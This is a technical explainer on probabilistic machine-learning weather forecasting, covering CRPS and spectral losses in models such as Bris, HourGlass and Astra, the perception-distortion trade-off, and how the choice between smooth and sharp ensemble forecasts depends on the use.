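Training on CRPS at each grid point worked less well for Bris, a regional model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* describes the model, which has a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries and a 31 km grid elsewhere. Like AIFS-CRPS, it receives separate random numbers at each point of its internal mesh. Of the three versions the group compared, the one trained on squared error turned showers into wide areas of light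 rain. The one trained on CRPS at each grid point produced distinct showers but covered them in small-scale noise, with clearly too much power below about 10 km.

To fix this, the third version also applies CRPS to the waves in the map. It takes the Fourier transform of each regional forecast and of the real map, computes CRPS for every coefficient, and adds the result to the loss with a weight of 0.1. Each coefficient is a sum over all grid points, so its spread depends on how the points vary together. In the dot example, the simplest coefficient is the total brightness, which is always 1 in a real frame. Lighting the pixels independently gives a total between 0 and 4 and an expected CRPS of 0.17 on this coefficient, while generating frames with exactly one dot gives a CRPS of 0.

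Of the three versions, the one with the Fourier term had rain and wind spectra closest to those of the institute's physics-based model, though some noise remained. However, that version also trained on rollouts of up to 36 hours, while the version without the Fourier term had only the first part of the regional training, with single six-hour steps. Rollouts can also suppress noise, so the Fourier term may not explain the whole difference.

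At 254 Norwegian weather stations, the final model's CRPS was lower than the physics-based ensemble's by 13% for temperature, 10% for pressure, and about 1% for wind and rain. The forecasts in its ensemble still varied too little. The group attributes this to starting every forecast from the same map, although the present state is uncertain, and to the network partly overfitting its training data.

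### Hourly maps between six-hourly ones

The same approach can generate the frames between two given ones. Most weather networks forecast every six hours, but many users need hourly maps. *HourGlass* (Clare, Gahlen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes two forecast maps six hours apart and fills in the hours between them.

Uncertainty is greatest midway between two known states six hours apart. If a quantity drifted at random between them, its variance after three hours would be 1.8 times its variance after one hour. A network trained on squared error would therefore smooth the middle maps most, and a sequence made from a sharp ensemble would lose and regain detail every six hours. HourGlass instead trains on the almost fair CRPS with two members, so the uncertainty appears as greater spread between members rather than as blur.

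Hours that are each accurate on their own can still form an unrealistic sequence, just as pixels can form an unrealistic map. In an early version, the rain kept nearly the same pattern from the fourth to the sixth hour, then changed abruptly at the seventh, where the next window began with new random numbers. Clare and colleagues added CRPS terms for the minimum, maximum and mean over the window, and for the change from each hour to the next. Rain then developed more smoothly within each window, and the jump between windows became less abrupt. The regional version also has a Fourier term like the one in Bris. Both versions still underestimate the heaviest hourly rain.

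### One network evaluation per step at a quarter of a degree

Astra, a global ensemble model with a quarter-degree grid, combines two of these ideas. Choi and Hong (2026), in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, train it in two stages. In the first, the network learns through MeanFlow, a method related to diffusion, to turn random noise into a finished sample in one evaluation, instead of estimating an average at each noise level. Each sample is a possible change in the weather over six hours. The second stage trains the network on CRPS over two forecast steps.

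To make the variables and locations fit together, the second stage computes CRPS on internal features as well as on the predicted maps. It gets these features by feeding the maps into a frozen copy of Astra, as if to forecast the next steps. Each feature combines several variables and neighbouring places, so its distribution, like a Fourier coefficient's, depends on how they are related. Astra takes its last four states as input, so a prediction for 12 hours ahead affects the features of steps up to 30 hours ahead. In a smaller version of the network, adding the feature score lowered CRPS by 3.0% for the same training time.

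Choi and Hong ran three ensemble models on the same graphics processor and measured one 15-day forecast from each.

| Model | Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | MeanFlow, then CRPS | 36 seconds | 19.6 GiB |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS | 62 seconds | 49.3 GiB |
| GenCast | Diffusion | 37.5 minutes | 39.6 GiB |

Astra was about 60 times as fast as GenCast and cost about a tenth as much to train. Over the first ten days, both had a CRPS 7.1% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, averaged over five standard variables. Astra's forecasts stayed sharp despite the speed. Its members matched the spectra of ERA5 down to shorter wavelengths than the physics-based members did, for every variable and lead time that Choi and Hong examined. In a forecast of a deep storm over the Southern Ocean, single members of all three ensembles kept the spiral of gales after five days, while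 GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather gave smoother maps, especially after ten days.

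## Choosing between a smooth and a sharp prediction

When the future is uncertain, a sharp frame has a higher expected squared error than the best smooth one. The size of the increase depends on how the model makes the frame sharp, and whether the increase matters depends on what the prediction is for. An ensemble makes the choice easier because the average of its sharp members is close to the smooth forecast, but it requires many runs.

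### The price in squared error

In the example used for the spectral losses, the real value has a spread of 1 and the best smooth forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with it. This forecast has a squared error of 0.64, and rescaling it to a spread of 1 raises the error to 0.80.

A generative model instead draws one of the possible futures at random. The sample and the real value then differ from the smooth forecast independently, each with a variance of 0.64, so the squared error is 1.28, exactly double the minimum. Averaging $N$ samples divides the samples' share of this error by $N$:

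$$0.64 + \frac{0.64}{N} = 0.64\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

| Forecast | Spread | Correlation with the real value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0 | – | 1 |
| Best smooth forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Smooth forecast, rescaled | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| One random sample | 1 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
| Average of 10 samples | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Average of 50 samples | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

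Even with a perfect model of the possible futures, one sample has a larger error than always forecasting the long-term average. The average of 50 samples has an error within 2% of the best possible. Averaging an ensemble therefore gives the smooth forecast when needed, but the 50 samples can't be recovered from their average.

Weather centres usually report the root mean squared error, which rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%, when the mean squared error doubles. At long lead times, even a perfect single forecast has a root mean squared error $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a perfect ensemble's average. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, trace this factor to a 1974 paper by Leith.

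### The perception-distortion trade-off

Changing the error measure doesn't remove the conflict. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved this for image restoration, where an algorithm estimates a clean picture from a damaged one. In frame prediction, the past frames take the place of the damaged picture.

Their term for the average error is distortion. They define realism through a test in which a viewer has to decide whether a picture is real or generated. The best possible viewer succeeds with probability

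$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated pictures. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, which leaves the viewer guessing, and 1 when they don't overlap. Blau and Michaeli proved that the smallest achievable $d$ can never fall as the permitted distortion gets tighter. This holds for any distortion measure, including structural similarity and distances between a classifier's features, although the trade-off tends to be milder for measures that capture the content of a picture.

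They also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, because a random sample from the possible originals is perfectly realistic and has exactly twice that minimum. They then compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs fourfold. None combined the lowest distortion with the highest realism, and the most realistic ones had nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times the root mean squared error of the most accurate.

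Only algorithms close to the limit must trade accuracy for sharpness. A network that loses detail because of its design can become both sharper and more accurate, as the larger video networks did.

The worked example shows that a random sample isn't always the cheapest realistic forecast. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact minimum for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism:

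$$D(P) = D^* + (P^* - P)^2 .$$

Here $D^*$ is the error of the best smooth forecast, $P^*$ is its distance from the real distribution, and $P$ is the distance the user will accept, up to $P^*$. For normal distributions with the same mean, the distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so $P^* = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. A fully realistic forecast ($P = 0$) then has an error of $0.64 + 0.4^2 = 0.80$, which is the error of the rescaled forecast.

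Making a smooth forecast slightly more realistic adds little error. A forecast with a spread of 0.8, halfway between the smooth and the rescaled one, has an error of 0.68, so it adds only a quarter of the error that full rescaling does. Freirich and colleagues proved that blending the smooth forecast with the best fully realistic one gives the lowest error at every level of realism in between. A developer with one model of each kind can therefore adjust the sharpness without training a third.

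### A storm over one of two towns

Rescaling works in the example because the values follow a bell curve, but rainfall does not. Suppose a storm of 12 mm/h will hit one of two towns, with equal chance, and leave the other dry. The best smooth map has 6 mm/h over both, and rescaling cannot make one town wet and the other dry because it keeps the two values equal.

The table compares this map with a sharp map that puts the storm over one of the two towns at random, and with a large ensemble in which half the members put it over one town and half over the other. For a single forecast, CRPS equals the absolute error.

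| Forecast | Squared error, summed over both towns | CRPS per town (mm/h) | Warning level of 10 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm/h over both towns | 72 | 6 | Never reached |
| 12 mm/h over one town, chosen at random | 144 | 6 | Reached in one town, the wrong one half the time |
| Ensemble | 72 for its average | 3 | 50% chance in each town |

A random sample here has exactly twice the expected squared error of the smooth forecast. No realistic forecast does better, because the total rain is certain but its location is completely unknown. Freirich and colleagues identify this as the situation in which random sampling is optimal.

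### Totals

A reservoir operator whose catchment covers both towns needs the total, which the smooth map gives correctly. The smooth map is also the best forecast of what one town will receive on average over many such storms. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather networks, describes good forecasts of average weather as sufficient for some applications.

The network must have been trained on squared error, because a map of medians would show no rain if the storm were equally likely to hit any of three towns.

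Anyone who already runs an ensemble can average it to get a smooth forecast. *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) describes a model that adds fine detail to a coarse rain forecast. The mean of 30 of its samples gives a stable estimate of the expected rain but weakens sharp local extremes. By the formula above, the mean of 30 perfect samples would have only 3% more squared error than the best smooth forecast.

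### Warnings

The smooth map never reaches the 10 mm/h warning level, although rain in one of the towns is certain to exceed it. Lowering the level to 5 mm/h would help in this case, but it would also set off warnings for steady, harmless rain of 6 mm/h.

The probability is more useful because it can be compared with the cost of acting. In the cost/loss model, which Price and colleagues use to judge GenCast, it is best to prepare when the probability of an event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing prevents. Suppose flood barriers cost €50,000 per town and prevent €1 million of damage, a ratio of 0.05. With the smooth map, neither town prepares and the storm causes €1 million of damage. With the random sharp map, one town prepares and the expected cost is €550,000. With the ensemble, both prepare for €100,000. If the barriers cost €600,000 per town, neither should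 prepare, and the smooth map would happen to lead to the right decision.

Price and colleagues measure the benefit as relative economic value, which is 0 for decisions based on long-term frequencies and 1 for a perfect forecast. For extreme heat one day ahead and a cost/loss ratio of 0.05, GenCast's value was 1.9 times that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was 11% higher than the ensemble's one day ahead and 106% higher five days ahead.

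A generative model isn't always necessary. If a network learns to predict 1 wherever rain exceeds 10 mm/h and 0 elsewhere, the output that minimises squared error is the probability of exceeding that threshold, here 50% for each town. But these two probabilities don't show that the towns will never flood together, which an emergency service with pumps for only one town needs to know. The ensemble contains this information.

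*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* includes a forecast by the regional model Bris of Storm Dave, which struck southern Norway on 5 April 2026. A map shows the probability, forecast 48 hours ahead, that the day's strongest wind would pass a warning threshold. The threshold is given as 20.8 m/s in the text but 24 m/s in the caption. Because the map uses the daily maximum, a forecast that has the storm arriving a few hours early or late doesn't count as a miss. Bris gave high probabilities along the exposed coast, over a wider area than the physics-based ensemble, which may be a sign of overconfidence. Both gave low probabilities at some stations where the wind did pass the threshold.

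A model that scores well on single-valued forecasts may still give poor probabilities. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested models on the Indian monsoon. At 15 days, the model FuXi-S2S beat the baseline on absolute error, false alarms and misses, but did worse on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. The cause may be the small sample or ensemble members that resemble each other too closely.

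### Extremes

Smoothing affects rare events most. In the worked example, assuming bell-shaped distributions, the real value exceeds 2 (two standard deviations) 2.3% of the time. The smooth forecast, whose standard deviation is 0.6, exceeds 2 only 0.04% of the time, about one fiftieth as often.

Restoring the spread makes the forecast exceed 2 as often as the real value does, but usually at different times. When the rescaled forecast exceeds 2, the real value also does so only about 24% of the time. For a single random sample, the figure is about 11%. A single sharp map can therefore show how severe events can be, but it is a poor guide to when one will happen.

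An ensemble needs many members to capture rare events. An event with a 1% chance is absent from all 50 members of a perfect ensemble 61% of the time. For someone who should act on a 1% risk, a fast model that can produce hundreds of members may be more useful than a slightly sharper one.

Making predictions sharper does not stop models from underestimating unprecedented events. Garg and colleagues showed mathematically that models trained on past data underestimate record-breaking extremes by an amount proportional to how far the event exceeds the record. They found the same pattern in tests on heatwaves and cold spells between 2021 and 2023.

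### Input to another model

Suppose the towns' drains can carry 8 mm/h. A drainage model run on the smooth map calculates no overflow, although one town will have 4 mm/h too much. The right procedure is to run the drainage model on each ensemble member and average the results. If a model only adds up or averages its inputs, one run on the smooth map gives the same result.

Averaging can also make predicted wind speeds too low. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the east or from the west, the average of the two vectors is zero, although the speed is 10 m/s either way. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low for this reason, while GenCast's, computed separately for each sample, had hardly any bias. They also used a simplified formula to convert forecasts into power for 5,344 wind farms. For groups of farms, GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better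 than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to two days ahead.

*AirCast-SR* (2026) describes a kilometre-scale weather model that gives up some accuracy at individual points for realistic structure, because flood forecasts, sudden changes in wind power and hazard predictions depend on small-scale variation. Subich and colleagues add that smooth forecasts are less suitable for data assimilation, which combines a forecast with new observations to estimate the present state of the atmosphere.

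### Pictures for a viewer

Viewers of a generated video usually have no real future to compare it with. In that case a single random sample is the best choice, and it doesn't matter that its expected squared error is twice that of the average prediction. Rescaling the blurred average can raise its contrast but can't restore lost detail, such as the features of a face.

People plan around weather maps, and a single ensemble member doesn't show which showers are predictable, so it is safer to show that member next to a map of probabilities or to show several members at once.

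### Planning by a robot

If a person in front of a robot is equally likely to step left or right, a network trained with squared error to predict pixels will show a faint person on each side. A network trained the same way to predict the person's position will put them in the middle, where they won't be.

The general rule for such decisions, given in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If a collision has a loss of 100, stopping has a loss of 10, and each side has a 50% chance of a collision, then passing on either side has an expected loss of 50, so the robot should stop. A robot that plans with one sharp sample would pass on the side that looks free in that sample and collide half the time. If the chance of a collision on one side were only 2%, passing there would have an expected loss of 2 and would be better than stopping.

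The robot therefore needs to sample enough futures for each action it considers to include the dangerous ones. If a dangerous outcome has a 20% chance, ten samples will miss it about one time in nine. When the next moments are nearly certain, as with a box on a conveyor belt, one deterministic prediction is enough.

### The case for the smooth forecast

The smooth map is the right choice when someone wants the expected rain at each point. Any extra detail in a single map is partly invented, and a random sample has twice the squared error. The smooth map also takes only one model run. Records of past forecasts can turn it into probabilities. For example, if more than 10 mm/h fell after half of all 6 mm/h forecasts, the next 6 mm/h forecast implies a 50% chance of more than 10 mm/h.

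*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows what goes wrong when forecasts are scored by a measure that doesn't match what the forecaster was asked for. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the process and always gives the true mean, while a pessimist always predicts 0.05. The informed forecaster has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. On this view, blurry weather predictions result from asking for a mean and expecting a realistic image, not from a defect in squared error.

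That argument holds for anyone who needs the mean. But a mean of 6 mm/h can come from steady rain that is certain or from an even chance of 12 mm/h or no rain. Past records mix the two cases, so the probabilities they give are right on average but wrong for each case. They also can't show that only one of the two towns will be hit. Most people read a weather map as a picture of what will happen, and a smooth map shows them weather that may never occur. A good ensemble serves both groups but takes more computing.

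### Lower error without more skill

Squared error can rank a smooth model above a more skilful sharp one. Suppose a sharp forecast and the real value both have a spread of 1, and their correlation is 0.65. The forecast's squared error is 0.70, worse than the 0.64 of a smooth forecast with a correlation of 0.6. Multiplying the sharp forecast by 0.65 lowers its error to 0.58, which shows that it contains more information than the smooth one.

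Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, applied this correction to their own model and to HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. They multiplied each wavenumber of each forecast by the factor that minimised its squared error, with separate factors for every variable, level and lead time. By the earlier formulas, the best factor is the coherence divided by the amplitude ratio. They fitted the factors on 2017 data and tested them on 2018 data. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time before this optimal blurring and 88.0% after. The blurring usually narrowed the gap between the two forecasts but rarely changed which had the lower error.

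Lam and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. Scaling each wavenumber by a single factor blurs the whole globe equally, so it can't keep predictable detail along a mountain range while smoothing unpredictable showers elsewhere. A neural network can learn to do both, so some of GraphCast's remaining lead could come from better-placed smoothing.

Brenowitz and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every model as a lagged ensemble, a method Subich and colleagues later used for their tuned GraphCast. As single forecasts, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had lower errors than HRES, and GraphCast's lead grew with lead time. As ensembles, all three were virtually tied, though Pangu-Weather had the best CRPS for 500 hPa height at many lead times. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that training on long rollouts improved GraphCast's single forecasts by reducing their variation but did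 not improve its probabilistic skill. However, Lam and colleagues found that longer rollout training lowered the error at long lead times even after optimal blurring, so it may improve the forecast of the mean in ways that a simple filter can't reproduce.

Scores designed to tolerate small displacements can also favour smooth maps. *ForeSay* (2026), which describes a rain nowcasting model, reports this for the fractions skill score, which compares the share of rainy pixels in each neighbourhood. Smooth rival models did well on this score and on CRPS but left out heavy rain, and one had a critical success index of only 0.009 at high rain rates. In theory, an ensemble with the right spread scores at least as well as a smooth map on CRPS, so a sharp model's poor CRPS may also mean that its samples vary too little. The ForeSay model had the best CRPS up to ten minutes ahead, when the rain had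 hardly moved.

### Matching the prediction to its use

Each use needs its own score, and a model should be compared with others on that score.

| Use | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and averages | One smooth forecast, or the average of an ensemble | Squared error |
| Warnings | An ensemble, or a network that predicts the probability directly | Brier score, economic value |
| Extremes | A large ensemble | Brier score at high thresholds |
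| Input to another model | Each ensemble member, run separately | CRPS of the final result, such as wind power |
| Picture for a viewer | One random sample | Human judgments, FVD |
| Planning by a robot | Several samples for each possible action | Average cost of the chosen actions |
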